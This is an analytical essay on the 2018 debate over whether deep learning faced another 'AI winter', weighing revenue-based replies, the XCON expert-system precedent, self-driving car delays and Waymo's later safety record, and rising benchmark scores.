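Henry Kautz of the University of Rochester treated AI's usefulness as a danger in a February 2020 lecture. In the abstract of *The Third AI Summer*, Kautz (2020) warned that AI "now works well enough" for people to use it against human freedom and dignity, and that some were already doing so. He also counted disillusionment and retrenchment among the dangers, so he had not ruled out another winter. He was more confident in the slides for a 2021 version in Taipei, by which time about a year and a half had passed without a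 collapse. One slide in that version, also titled *The Third AI Summer* (Kautz, 2021), is headed "Why Winter Might Not Return", and another soon after it is headed "It Just Works".

*AI Winter Sets In* most plainly connects useful products to research funding. This 2019 Halloween piece appeared in the newsletter of deeplearning.ai, Ng's online education company. It presents an AI winter as one of the season's scary stories, but says there is reason not to be very scared because AI "is generating significant revenue, creating a sustainable economic model for continued investment".

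### From a working product to a research budget

The full reply has three premises: AI products work now, working products bring in revenue, and that revenue keeps money flowing into research.

Hardly anyone disputed that AI was already useful. Piekniewski himself granted that deep learning had real applications in image search, speech recognition and perhaps surveillance. He complained that they were almost three years old, and that a session on applications at a big machine-learning conference in Sydney had been "superbly underwhelming". A shortage of new products would worry an investor who had paid for them, but a three-year-old speech recogniser can keep making money for a long time.

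The second premise is harder to check. Phone makers do not usually charge separately for speech recognition, and most people use Google's translation for free. Any revenue from these features comes through advertising or phone sales, where outsiders cannot easily separate it from the rest. Ng inferred that revenue was growing from the growth in people, projects and companies, but salaries and projects are costs, and headcount also grows in a bubble. He had better evidence from running Baidu's AI group, where he had watched improved speech recognition and web search reach customers. He also had a financial interest in the answer, because he ran a fund that invested in AI start-ups.

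Hinton's argument has a different gap. Google had kept its promises about speech, photos and translation, so those promises were not hype. But Piekniewski was worried about the promises about cars, and success in the other areas did not mean that those would be kept. Hinton had shown that AI was not all hype, but Piekniewski had not claimed that it was.

The third premise matters most for a winter, and it does not follow from the other two. A profitable company can pay its shareholders or improve its existing product and spend nothing on research. A company can also fund research that isn't profitable, as Alphabet did with its research subsidiary, DeepMind. DeepMind had cost Alphabet 570 million dollars as of 2018, and some observers warned that the expense might signal a wider loss of confidence. Alphabet could afford it because it earned a great deal from advertising, whether or not DeepMind's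 research ever paid for itself.

Research that improves the products a company earns money from is a better argument for continued funding than a list of things a phone can do. Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, told Ford that his researchers had worked with the teams responsible for search ranking, Translate and Gmail. Cutting that research would have meant giving up improvements to products that Google's business already depended on.

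### Profitable AI and disappointed investors

Piekniewski, replying to his critics in June 2018, accepted that AI had useful applications but denied that they affected his argument. "It actually does not matter how much money AI brings today," he wrote. He argued that investors would judge their returns against their expectations, and that their biggest bets were on autonomous vehicles, which he considered the application least likely to succeed.

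He added that such a vehicle makes economic sense only if it is truly autonomous. A taxi company that uses safety drivers still has to pay them. Investors in self-driving cars were therefore betting on full autonomy, which was a distant goal, and could expect little income until then.

AI could be profitable and still lose its investors. Suppose investors have put $10 billion into AI, with $7 billion in self-driving cars and $3 billion in speech and image software. They expect yearly profits of $2 billion from the cars and $300 million from the software. Five years later, the cars earn nothing and the software earns $450 million a year, 50% more than they expected.

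AI is now profitable and the software is a success, but the investors expected 23 per cent a year on their 10 billion and are getting 4.5 per cent. If they could have earned 7 per cent from a chain of supermarkets, many of them will wish they had, and some will take what money they can out of AI, even though Hinton could truthfully point to its use in their phones.

The result depends heavily on the share that went into cars. If the same investors had put 1 billion into cars and 9 billion into software, with the same results per dollar, they would have expected about 1.19 billion a year and received 1.35 billion. They would have been pleased with AI even though the cars would still have failed completely.

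So Piekniewski's reasoning is sound, but it depends on the claim that cars dominated investment in AI, and he gave no figure for this. The newsletter, citing a study by PricewaterhouseCoopers and CB Insights, reported that venture funds had put 9.3 billion dollars into AI start-ups in 2018, over 70 per cent more than the year before. That total does not show whether cars dominated, because it does not separate them from the rest and leaves out what big companies spent internally, including Alphabet's spending on Waymo.

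His answer also holds only if investors treat AI as a single thing. In the first version of the example, the software returned 15 per cent on investment. An investor who looked at the two businesses separately would leave cars and buy more software, while one who looked only at the combined return of 4.5 per cent would leave both. Investors do sometimes leave both in such cases, especially in a panic, but Piekniewski offered no evidence that most would.

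The best version of the reply from revenue is that organisations with earnings could keep funding research even if investors pulled out across the field. The software companies in the example would still make 450 million dollars a year and could spend some of it on research without anyone's approval, which a start-up with no income could not do.

Ng and Piekniewski disagreed less than it seems, since both thought that winters come when a technology delivers less than people expected. Ng judged that companies' expectations of deep learning were based on results, and that only the hopes for AGI were too high. Piekniewski judged that the expectations were based mostly on self-driving cars. Ng had a stake in those too, as a board member of Drive.ai. He told Ford that self-driving cars might arrive in limited, well-mapped areas by the end of 2018, but could take several decades elsewhere. Drive.ai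 nearly ran out of money the following year, but this was not evidence against Ng's claim about revenue from uses other than cars.

### Useful AI before the last winter

Companies also had useful AI in the late 1980s, but that did not prevent a winter. The best-known of these systems is XCON, an expert system at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC).

DEC's customers could choose from a wide range of components, and some orders combined incompatible parts or left out essential ones. Technical editors checked each order by hand, which caused a bottleneck, and many attempts to automate the work had failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University and several colleagues then wrote XCON, a program that used hand-written rules to complete each order and work out where the components should go in the cabinets. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon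 (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with an accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent, and saved DEC an estimated 25 million dollars a year.

Hinton's reply would have applied very well to XCON, an AI system that was already valuable and that a large company, DEC, depended on every day. Ng's claim that the technologies before the earlier winters "were really not that useful" is harder to reconcile with XCON. His other claim, that their value fell short of expectations, is still consistent with it, because XCON was worth a lot to DEC but much less than people hoped for from expert systems in general.

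One weakness was the cost of upkeep. *R1 And Beyond* (Polit, 1984) described the work from inside DEC. The system arrived in 1980 with about 750 rules, and had about 1,000 when DEC's own staff took over maintenance roughly a year later and 2,500 by the time Polit wrote. Most of the engineers who first maintained it were not AI experts, and none knew the programming language it used. DEC had to keep changing the rules as it introduced new equipment, and Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. According to Middlesex University, the system later needed expensive rewriting.

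XCON also helped raise the expectations that later collapsed. Polit recalled that AI became widely known around 1982, after XCON's commercial success and that of several academic systems, and that some American corporations then wanted their own expert systems. He ended by warning against inflated expectations. A useful product can therefore make a winter more likely if its success persuades people to pay for other products that will not work as well.

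Moreover, the savings went to DEC and did not help the companies that sold Lisp machines. Kautz's slides attribute the second winter partly to the collapse of the Lisp machine market, the cost of maintaining expert systems, and the failure of a large Japanese programme to build AI hardware and software, all of which could happen while XCON still worked.

DEC's experience also bears on the premise that revenue pays for research. The company had successful AI products, but it found research harder to fund than more products. It set up a group of four AI specialists with two years of funding, after which other departments were supposed to pay for the group's work. Polit reports that this arrangement favoured short projects with quick results over longer work that could have supported many applications. DEC later created a central AI organisation to correct this.

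Neural networks, Hinton's own field, are a second example. He told Ford that backpropagation, the method still used to train them, had produced moderately impressive applications by the late 1980s and early 1990s, such as reading handwritten digits and predicting credit card fraud. "We thought it was going to be amazing," he said, "but actually, it was just pretty good." Although the networks were useful, most machine-learning researchers lost interest in them when other methods did better on small datasets with less adjustment.

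The fear that failed autonomous vehicles would set off a wider collapse in AI also predated 2018. In lecture slides, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell quotes Drew McDermott, a panellist in the 1984 discussion of a coming winter, who imagined funding collapsing "as autonomous vehicles fail to roll". Every start-up would then fail, and nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI. On the next line, Mitchell gives the web address of Piekniewski's post. McDermott's scenario was much like the 2018 forecast, and he described it while XCON was in daily use.

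### What had changed by 2018

One difference was who funded the research. In the first winter, governments could do great damage on their own by cutting funding. Kautz recalls that the Mansfield Amendment, a 1969 American law, made DARPA stop funding basic undirected research. By 2019, according to the newsletter, AI research relied less than ever on government and institutional money. Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Baidu and Tencent had all invested heavily in deep learning and used it across their businesses. Seven of Ford's 23 interviewees worked or had worked for Google or its parent, Alphabet.

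Rich companies are safer patrons than start-ups because they have other income, but they are not necessarily more patient than governments. Steve Hanson, who was optimistic about AI, told AIhub that the corporate world is where "you find huge shifts", since managers have to respond to results much faster than academics do. He thought that a dramatic failure of an overhyped product could cause a backlash. The newsletter similarly warns that severe shortfalls in earnings at major AI companies could turn press coverage from cheerful to relentlessly critical. Research was concentrated in a few companies, so it would have suffered badly if a few boards had changed their minds.

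Kautz's slides hint that governments may also fund AI. In one, he asks whether supremacy in AI amounts to supremacy in the world. A government that believes it does may pay for AI without expecting a profit. The surveillance that worried Kautz is also useful to some governments whether or not a company makes money from it. Such funding supports the claim that AI was useful more than the claim that it was profitable.

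The other big difference was that many products used the same method. XCON's 2,500 rules were about DEC's computers. A bank that wanted an expert system to assess loans could borrow the general approach, but it had to find its own experts and write its own rules. Deep learning was easier to apply to new problems. Hinton recalls that two students at Toronto built a better speech recogniser in 2009, that they and a third student took the work to IBM, Microsoft and Google, and that these companies' laboratories all switched to neural networks over the next few years. Computer vision began to switch too in 2012. An improvement in training networks could now help several products at once, so a company that lost interest in cars still had reasons to employ people who could improve the training.

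Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, however, passed on a colleague's warning from industry that corporate funding might not last until newer projects produced useful results. When Google applied deep learning to speech, its engineers had 20 years of experience with speech signals and could add the new method to existing software. If management then asks for a self-driving car, the engineers may have neither the experience nor the software, so useful results take much longer and the early successes are a poor guide to the next project.

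A shared method can also spread problems, since a serious flaw in deep learning would affect every product that relies on it. Speech recognition and photo search were protected because customers found them useful despite their errors. Dietterich also mentioned the problem of keeping a learned system working as the world changes, so these systems still needed maintenance, as hand-written rules had. But companies could often handle a change by training a network on new data, which is usually easier than finding someone who understands 2,500 rules.

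### The money after 2018

The fairest test of the reply is the period between the forecasts and the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022. During those years self-driving cars kept disappointing people, and the field depended mainly on the kinds of product that Hinton and Ng had described. It did fairly well. In 2021 Vanian found businesses still paying for translation, call-centre software and other narrow uses, as one would expect if revenue was sustaining the field.

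It is not conclusive, because interest rates were very low for most of that time and investors were putting money into many things that earned little. A forecaster who had said in 2018 that low interest rates would keep AI going would also have had a case. The two explanations are easiest to separate inside large companies. Low rates help explain why a start-up with no customers could raise another round, but they explain less well why a company that already used neural networks for search and translation kept improving them.

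AI has brought in far more revenue since 2022 than it did in 2018, but this is weak support for the earlier reply. Most of the growth has come from language models that write, answer questions and produce code, which nobody was selling when Hinton spoke to Ford. This growth does not show that speech recognition and photo search could have sustained investment for as long on their own.

A company can also have revenue without making a profit. OpenAI's sales have grown very quickly, but it has lost large sums, and investors have kept funding it because they expect much larger returns later. Piekniewski was right that investors' decisions depend on expected returns, but he mistakenly thought they would keep expecting those returns mainly from self-driving cars.

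The reply therefore helps explain why funding lasted, at least for companies with products that tolerated errors and customers who used them, but it explains almost nothing about why AI became so much more capable. Ng told Ford that "we're nowhere near done building out all the things" possible with the existing methods. If research had stopped making progress in 2018, AI could have plateaued without a winter, because companies could still have spent a decade putting that year's networks into factories, hospitals and warehouses, and their revenue might have grown the whole time. Hinton also expected better systems because he believed the method improves with scale, but that belief does not depend on how many phones already used it.

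## The reply that slow deployment is not slow research

Earnings from search and translation could keep AI research going while self-driving cars were late, but they do not explain why the cars were late. If deep learning was the obstacle, the next ambitious product would probably run into it too. Some researchers thought the obstacle lay in driving, because companies had little experience of the problem, a car has to be much more reliable than most software, and engineers still wrote much of the driving system by hand. Each of these explanations contradicts premise 3, that the cars stalled because of limits of deep learning. These researchers attributed the delay to deployment lag, the time between a method working in research and working reliably in a product.

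### Why speech recognition came first

The first explanation is that Google's speech engineers had 20 years of experience and working software that they could add deep learning to, while engineers building a self-driving car had neither. Tom Dietterich passed this on from a colleague in industry in AIhub's March 2020 conversation.

A speech recogniser of the 2000s was a chain of separate programs. One cut the recording into short slices, another estimated which speech sound each slice contained, and others assembled the sounds into probable words. A neural network could replace the second program without changes to the others. Engineers also had transcribed recordings to train the network on, and they agreed to measure performance by the share of words the system got wrong. If the system made fewer errors with the network, a company could put it into phones fairly quickly.

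When Google began its car project in 2009, there was no driverless car on the market to improve. Its engineers had to work out which sensors to use, how to build the maps, and how to tell whether this year's car was safer than last year's. So a network that recognises pedestrians might work as well as one that recognises speech and still reach customers ten years later. That delay would not be evidence that the method has reached its limits.

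This explanation gets weaker with time. University researchers had been building self-driving vehicles since the 1980s, and by March 2020 Google had been working on one for about eleven years. Inexperience can explain why cars took longer than speech, but it could not explain a car that still didn't work in 2040. Anyone who relies on it must therefore expect the cars to work eventually, which makes the explanation testable.

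The reply is also compatible with deep learning having limits. Dietterich thought the difficulty of "maintaining safety guarantees as surprises happen" was partly technical. Oskar von Stryk already saw some of these limits and expected self-driving cars to need a combination of approaches. If companies had lost patience, as Dietterich's colleague feared, they might have cut funding even if nothing was wrong with the method.

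### How reliable a car has to be

In an August 2018 interview, Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, said that for self-driving cars to reach "99.9999 percent safety" by the early 2020s, the number of interventions by safety drivers would have to fall by more than 60 per cent every year. Recode's *Andrew Moore, dean of Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science* (2018) describes him as personally pessimistic that the cars would be ready by then. Popular Science, which quoted him, reported that interventions had fallen by 20 per cent in some years and by single-digit percentages in others.

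These rates compound, so the gap between them is much wider than it looks. If interventions per mile fall by a fraction r each year, the share left after n years is (1 − r)ⁿ. If a car needs help once every 1,000 miles and has to get to once every million, (1 − r)ⁿ must equal 1/1,000, which gives n = log 1,000 / −log(1 − r).

| Yearly cut in interventions | Left after five years, out of 1,000 | Years to a thousandfold improvement |
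|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 31 | 10 |
| 20% | 328 | 31 |
| 8% | 659 | 83 |

If we count from Moore's interview, the car would be ready in 2026 at 60 per cent a year and in 2049 at 20 per cent. The thousandfold target is only an illustration. Moore's remark implies a smaller gap, since four years at 60 per cent is a 39-fold improvement. The same improvement would take about 16 years at 20 per cent.

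Moore was probably too pessimistic about the leading companies. The California reports show that Waymo's interventions per mile fell by only 8 per cent in 2017, but by 49 per cent in 2018 on Waymo's own figures. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group critical of the industry, counted 76 occasions in 2018 when a Waymo test driver took control, or one every 16,447 miles. That would make the fall 66 per cent. Cruise's interventions per mile fell by 76 per cent, from one every 1,254 miles to one every 5,205. These figures have the faults already described, above all that companies choose where they test.

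One good year is also easier than seven in a row. Engineers can fix the common faults first, and the remaining faults are rarer and take more miles to find. The blogger strangecosmos, in *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, quotes an October 2025 interview in which Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, calls this a "march of nines". Getting from 90 to 99 per cent reliability takes about as much work as getting to 90, and so does each further nine. Karpathy thought that Tesla had added two or three nines in his five years there. Two nines in five years would mean cutting the failure rate by 60 per cent a year, which Moore had thought out of reach, though Karpathy was plainly guessing at the number.

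In most software, cutting errors by 20 per cent a year would be very welcome. At that rate, a dictation program that gets five words in a hundred wrong would get fewer than two wrong after five years. It would also have been worth using at the start, because users can spot and correct a wrong word in a few seconds. A driving error can kill someone, and there may be only a second or two to catch it. A passenger who has to watch for errors might as well drive. People are also bad at watching a system that is nearly always right, as the distracted safety driver in the Uber crash was.

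How reliable a product must be therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how easily a person can catch it. Mistakes in dictation and photo search do little harm and are easy to catch, unlike mistakes in driving. Steve Hanson told AIhub that deep learning looked promising for detecting cancers, but he expected doctors to resist it "dramatically" and thought that systems in finance and healthcare "really have to work". Karpathy made a similar comparison with software in 2025, where a mistake in a hobby program hardly matters but one in production code can leak the personal data of millions. By this explanation, deployment should be slow in some other fields too, but that is still far from a winter for AI as a whole.

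In *The Masterminds Behind Toyota's Self-Driving Cars Say AI Still Has a Way*, Ross interviewed Gill Pratt, who became head of the Toyota Research Institute in 2015 and had considered how reliable self-driving cars would need to be before most of the industry did. The night after he signed his contract, Pratt could not sleep and began to calculate. He estimated that Toyota's cars drive about ten billion miles a year. If they all drove themselves and made one serious mistake every million miles, they would make 10,000 a year. His mileage estimate was probably too low, since a million cars driving 10,000 miles each would cover that distance, and Toyota sells several million cars a year. Pratt also suspected that the public would forgive a computer less readily than a human driver, because people can imagine having made the driver's mistake themselves.

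But Pratt also blamed deep learning. He thought the hardest part of driving was predicting what people would do. A driver who sees a mother holding a child's hand at a red light expects them to wait, but is less sure about two teenagers with skateboards. Pratt argued that the driver knows this from understanding what it is to be a parent or a teenager, without having seen 100,000 examples. A network can learn the same distinction from examples, but only if its makers know to supply them. His colleague Wolfram Burgard added that cars needed far more data than anyone had expected, and that progress was continuing, but more slowly than a few years earlier.

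Pratt's two explanations are compatible. A system that learns from examples does worst where examples are rare. Getting a rare word wrong does little harm in dictation, but a mistake in a rare driving situation can be fatal. So a real weakness of deep learning probably did delay self-driving cars, but it mattered so much only because driving has to be safe even in rare situations. Those who replied that the cars had revealed no limit of deep learning went too far. They had a better case for saying that the same limit would do much less harm elsewhere, which amounts to denying premise 4.

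### The complaint that too little of the car was learned

Some people in the industry saw the delay of self-driving cars as a reason to use more deep learning, not less. They argued that if engineers had written most of the driving system by hand, the delay was evidence against hand-written rules.

Karpathy had supplied the general idea in his November 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. Programmers write each instruction in ordinary software. In what Karpathy called Software 2.0, people collect examples of the behaviour they want and lay out the rough structure of a network, and training then searches for parameters that produce the behaviour. When the network fails on rare cases, its makers add more labelled examples of them instead of writing a new rule. Karpathy thought this was already replacing hand-written code in translation, the game of Go and many other areas. In speech recognition, he wrote,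 networks had at first replaced one program in the chain but now did almost everything.

The essay does not mention driving, which was not an obvious candidate for early change. Karpathy expected the change to come soonest where "repeated evaluation is possible and cheap". It is easy to check whether a program has won a game of Go, but checking whether a car avoids rare accidents takes millions of miles of driving. He also admitted that networks can "silently fail", which is more dangerous in a car than in software that sorts photos.

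The founders of Wayve, a start-up from Cambridge, England, applied the idea to cars most directly. They were right that the vast majority of companies divided driving into perception, prediction, planning and control, and wrote the rules for planning by hand. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), which presents Wayve's method, reports the same and says the companies' approach assumes that engineers can list every driving situation and write rules for all of them.

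In July 2018, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues tried the alternative on a small electric car in *Learning to Drive in a Day*. The network received the image from a single camera and the car's speed and steering angle, and it set the steering and speed. Its reward was the distance the car travelled before the safety driver took over. The network started from random parameters and learned by trial and error, and after a handful of attempts the car could keep to its lane. The researchers had given it no map and no rules about lanes.

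The experiment used a 250-metre stretch of road, and the researchers could discard an attempt when another driver wanted to get past. It therefore showed that a car can learn to follow a lane, but gave no evidence about how it would handle traffic. Kendall and colleagues conceded that a car with this reward might learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right across traffic in Britain. They also saw a problem with learning from human drivers, because nobody can collect a demonstration for every situation a car may meet.

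By the following year Wayve was making much larger claims. Its press release of April 2019, which Lidar News' *Wayve’s AI Revolution* (2019) reproduces, noted that ten years of commercial development and five billion dollars a year had put no commercial self-driving cars on the road. The company's answer was that intelligent behaviour "cannot be hand-coded, but can be learned through experience". Alex Kendall, one of the founders, gave the argument its clearest form in a set of slides. In them, Kendall (2019), in *Machine Learning to Drive*, put side by side two trends:

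- The performance of hand-designed cars was "saturating" however many engineers worked on them, according to California's disengagement reports.
- End-to-end deep learning was "winning everywhere", including image recognition, speech synthesis, complex games and question answering.

Kendall thinks hand-designed systems work in constrained settings, where engineers can list what may happen. In the open world, engineers cannot identify every edge case, but a learned system improves as it gets more data.

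If Kendall was right, a plateau in self-driving cars would be a reason to put more money into deep learning, and Piekniewski's argument would lead to the wrong conclusion. But there was little evidence of a plateau. In 2018, Cruise's interventions per mile had fallen by about three-quarters and Waymo's by nearly half or more. Success at games and question answering also shows little about driving, where errors do much more harm. Kendall also had a company to promote, and his last slide invited people to apply for jobs.

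Nvidia's attempt at end-to-end driving was more direct evidence against the Wayve view, because its car had needed human help every few miles. Pratt told Ross that the approach had in general "been found not to work very well", which was why companies divided the problem into blocks and coded some of them by hand.

Piekniewski rejected Software 2.0 in October 2018. It reminded him of the "fifth generation" computers of the 1980s, which were supposed to program themselves once someone described the task in a logical language. The hype about them had collapsed along with expert systems, and he was "pretty certain this software 2.0 nonsense will share the same fate".

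The comparison is poor. Someone who used a logical language still had to describe the task exactly, and nobody knows how to describe a pedestrian in logic. Training needs only examples, and by 2018 it had already worked in speech and translation, while the fifth generation had no comparable success before its collapse. Piekniewski made a better objection in the same post. Karpathy had shown in a talk that some odd situations cars encounter are hard even for a person to label. If people can't tell what the right answer is, more labelled examples won't teach it to a network.

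The later record does not fully support either of them. Software 2.0 did not collapse, and learned systems now write much of the world's ordinary code. But if a lack of learning had held the cars back, the companies that relied most on learning should have reached the public first. Instead, Waymo did, using a mixture of learning and other methods. Strangecosmos quotes a 2021 talk by Drago Anguelov, then Waymo's head of research, who said that machine learning had to be supplemented with "expert domain knowledge" because handling cases with almost no examples was still an open research problem. Von Stryk, who expected cars to need combined approaches, was closer to this than Kendall was.

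Wayve had 600 employees by 2025, and Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* (2025) reports that SoftBank led a one-billion-dollar funding round for the company in 2024. This success is evidence that investors believe in learned driving, but it does not show that hand-written rules caused the delay of 2018.

### Asking pedestrians to adapt

Andrew Ng's explanation of what was holding the cars back was less convincing. In May 2018 he announced that Drive.ai, a start-up on whose board he sat, would offer rides in Frisco, Texas, from July. Ng (2018), in *Self-driving cars are here*, acknowledged that no company had a realistic plan for reading a construction worker's hand gestures, because computer vision was not good enough. Drive.ai would therefore run only in small areas agreed with the local government, where construction workers could contact its staff in some other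 way. It would paint its cars bright orange, fit them with outside panels to signal to pedestrians, and have a remote operator decide what to do when a car's software was uncertain. It would also ask local people to obey the law and be considerate towards the cars.

Most of this is sensible engineering. Ng was narrowing the problem until existing technology could solve it, and Pratt also expected driverless cars to come first at low speeds and in restricted areas. But Ng went further that summer. When The Verge asked him whether a car could cope with someone on a pogo stick, he said he thought many could at a crosswalk, then suggested that instead of "building AI to solve the pogo stick problem", companies should work with the government to ask people to behave.

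Brooks found this so odd that he pretended to doubt Ng had said it and attributed the words to a "Professor Confused". Self-driving cars were supposed to fit into existing streets and end road deaths. Brooks wrote that if governments can change how everyone behaves, they should do it today and save the 35,000 people who die on American roads each year, with no need for new cars. He also pointed out that driverless trains usually run behind glass walls or are watched by human staff, because their operators do not trust bystanders to keep clear.

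Ng defended himself to a reporter whose article appeared in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. He said that people had learned not to stand in front of trains and that drivers had learned to take care around school buses. Marcus replied that Ng was "just redefining the goalposts". Uber and Waymo told the same reporter they intended to build cars that could handle the world as it is.

Ng's examples are true, but they give his proposal little support. A train stays on its track and a school bus has a human driver, so people need to learn only a little about either. A self-driving car may appear on any street and fail in ways that a pedestrian can't predict. His proposal was also a poor defence of deep learning. Dietterich and Moore had explained why a good method might take a long time to meet a hard requirement. Ng was suggesting that companies lower the requirement, and so more or less conceding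 that the method could not meet it.

### The slump of 2022

If the problem was specific to driving, a slump in self-driving should not have spread to the rest of AI. The clearest test came in October 2022, when self-driving companies were in a slump. Oreskovic cited a Crunchbase survey of 14 that had recently gone public, whose market value had fallen by an average of 81 per cent since they listed. Velodyne, which made laser sensors for cars, was down 95 per cent, and Embark, which made software for self-driving trucks, was down 97 per cent. He also cited a Bloomberg Businessweek article that expected the technology to remain in testing until a breakthrough gave computers something like human reasoning.

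The same newsletter reported on generative AI, which produces text or pictures on request and was attracting investors in the same week that they were leaving another use of deep learning. That Monday, the image-generation company Stability AI announced that it had raised $101 million. The next day Jasper, which used AI to write marketing copy, raised $125 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion.

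Two funding rounds are weak evidence about total investment, and shares in many young technology companies fell in 2022 for reasons unrelated to driving. The choice of products is better evidence. A user of Stability AI's software can see that a hand in a picture has six fingers and ask for another picture. A marketing manager can read Jasper's copy before anyone else does. In both cases a mistake does little harm and a person can catch it, as one would expect from the argument from reliability.

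Self-driving companies kept struggling while the rest of AI boomed. In December 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, General Motors ended Cruise's taxi business, which investors had once valued at 30 billion dollars. If investors had still seen self-driving cars as the main test of deep learning, that should have frightened them, but they kept investing in language models.

Nobody who denied premise 3 had explained why investors would make this distinction. The argument about driving rules out a winter with technical causes, but it rules out a panic only if investors judge chatbots separately from self-driving taxis. In 2022 they did, perhaps because new products drew their attention elsewhere.

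### Waymo in 2026

The second prediction, that driverless cars would arrive late, has also largely come true. Karpathy recalls a faultless demonstration ride in a Waymo car in about 2014. Waymo began removing safety drivers in 2020, and by November 2026, according to Fortune, its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. Sources differ on how many places it serves, with 13 operating areas in one report and 15 metropolitan areas in another.

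Waymo's safety record is good. In September 2026 the company reported that its cars had been in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 841, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) gives the distance as 271 million driverless miles. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers, or roughly one every 1.5 million miles instead of one every 264,000.

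Waymo chose the comparison, so an outside estimate is useful. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 4.06 for human drivers. This advantage is smaller than the one Waymo reported, but still large. Both estimates cover cars that drive only where Waymo lets them, with help from remote staff, so they do not show that the cars would be as safe on a snowy mountain road.

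The distance is close to the 275 million miles that Rand estimated it would take to prove the cars safe. Waymo took until 2026 to drive about that far without a driver, while a translation company can test a new system on a million sentences in an afternoon. So the need to prove safety would have delayed deployment for a long time even if the learning had gone perfectly.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that one had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. The department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of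 its self-driving cars*, notes that it had offered them in only five of its areas. Safety problems had already forced it to halt freeway rides in California once that year. Its cars continued to carry passengers on city streets.

A company can therefore have fewer crashes than human drivers and still run into serious trouble over situations that most drivers handle without thinking. In 2018, Ng gave construction sites as an example of something computer vision could not yet manage. The ban also fits the view that driving is unusually hard. It came in a year when AI systems were proving famous mathematical theorems, and nobody took it as a sign that those systems were about to stall.

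### What remains of the point about edge cases

Sceptics had worried about edge cases from the start. Brooks's *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars* gave them as the main reason fully driverless cars would take much longer than the industry expected, though he thought many of his readers would live to see such cars. He was right about the timing. Marcus had considered a stronger possibility, that freak accidents would continue at much the same rate however many miles the cars drove. Waymo's record is strong evidence against this. It is hard to see how its cars could have become so much safer than human drivers if experience did not help at all with rare situations.

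Part of the improvement, however, came from methods that avoid edge cases instead of learning to handle them. According to strangecosmos, Waymo keeps its cars to selected streets and updates detailed maps with changes such as new construction zones. A car that does not know which lane to take can stop and ask a person, who may draw a path for it. Karpathy thinks companies have in some sense moved the driver out of passengers' sight instead of removing them. In 2025, he also doubted that such a service was economical yet. Waymo then had about 2,000 cars in commercial use, although it had made agreements in 2018 for up to 82,000.

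Rare situations also matter more as a fleet grows. Vincent Vanhoucke, an engineer at Waymo, has said that the company's cars encounter situations every week or month that a driver would meet once in a lifetime. Waymo's 271 million miles equal about 450 lifetimes of driving, assuming a person drives 10,000 miles a year for 60 years.

The sceptics were therefore right that deep learning handles rare cases badly and that more data would not quickly fix this. But they wrongly assumed that the weakness would be as damaging in other products as in self-driving cars. Waymo has to pay staff to stand by in case a car gets confused, and it has to keep the car from becoming dangerous when that happens. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter will probably read the draft anyway and can fix a bad sentence before sending it.

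## The reply that benchmark scores were still rising

Some people replied that deep learning itself was still improving, and pointed out that scores on benchmark tests were still rising. This was a separate argument from the one about the demands of driving, which explains only why self-driving cars were late.

This reply works better against the forecast of a plateau than against the forecast of a winter. It also counts against premise 4, that the limits behind the cars' trouble also apply to other applications, because if a method has reached its limits in reading or translation, its scores there should stop rising.

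### The AI Index

Some replies asserted progress without giving any scores. In Slashdot's January 2020 discussion *Are We on the Cusp of an 'AI Winter'?*, an anonymous commenter wrote that in actual AI research "nothing has changed", and another agreed that the work was progressing as usual. They may have been right, but neither gave evidence that readers could check.

The AI Index, a yearly survey based at Stanford University, did give numbers. In December 2018, about half a year after Piekniewski's post, Shoham, Perrault and colleagues (2018) wrote in *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* that technological performance was "improving across the board". They were not answering Piekniewski. But Yoav Shoham, who chaired the project, told Stanford News (2018) that the group wanted to inform the conversation about AI "with hard data". The article noted that such data helps investors and government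 agencies decide where to put their resources. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly AI Index 2018 machine learning report is required reading* (2018) listed continued progress on language tests among the survey's main lessons.

In the COCO challenge, a program has to find each object in a photograph and trace its outline, which is close to what a self-driving car has to do with its camera images. Shoham and colleagues report that the best precision on this task rose by 72 per cent between 2015 and 2018, which makes it hard to conclude that computer vision had stalled. But car companies were falling behind their own timetables in those years, so a much better vision score was evidently not enough to produce a finished self-driving car.

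The survey also listed tasks on which AI had matched or beaten people, with a warning that these were "highly specific" and did not show how well the systems would do at anything else. The case against premise 4 therefore has to rest on rising scores on many separate tests at once.

### Language tests that wore out

The best evidence for this reply came from language tasks. The GLUE benchmark appeared in May 2018, the same month as Piekniewski's post. It averages results on nine English tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, into a single score. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) describes how GLUE scores rose. The strongest simple baseline scored 63.7, OpenAI's first GPT model scored 72.8, and Google's BERT, released in autumn 2018, scored 80.2. By early July 2019 the best system had reached 88.4, above the estimated score of 87.1 for non-expert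 humans.

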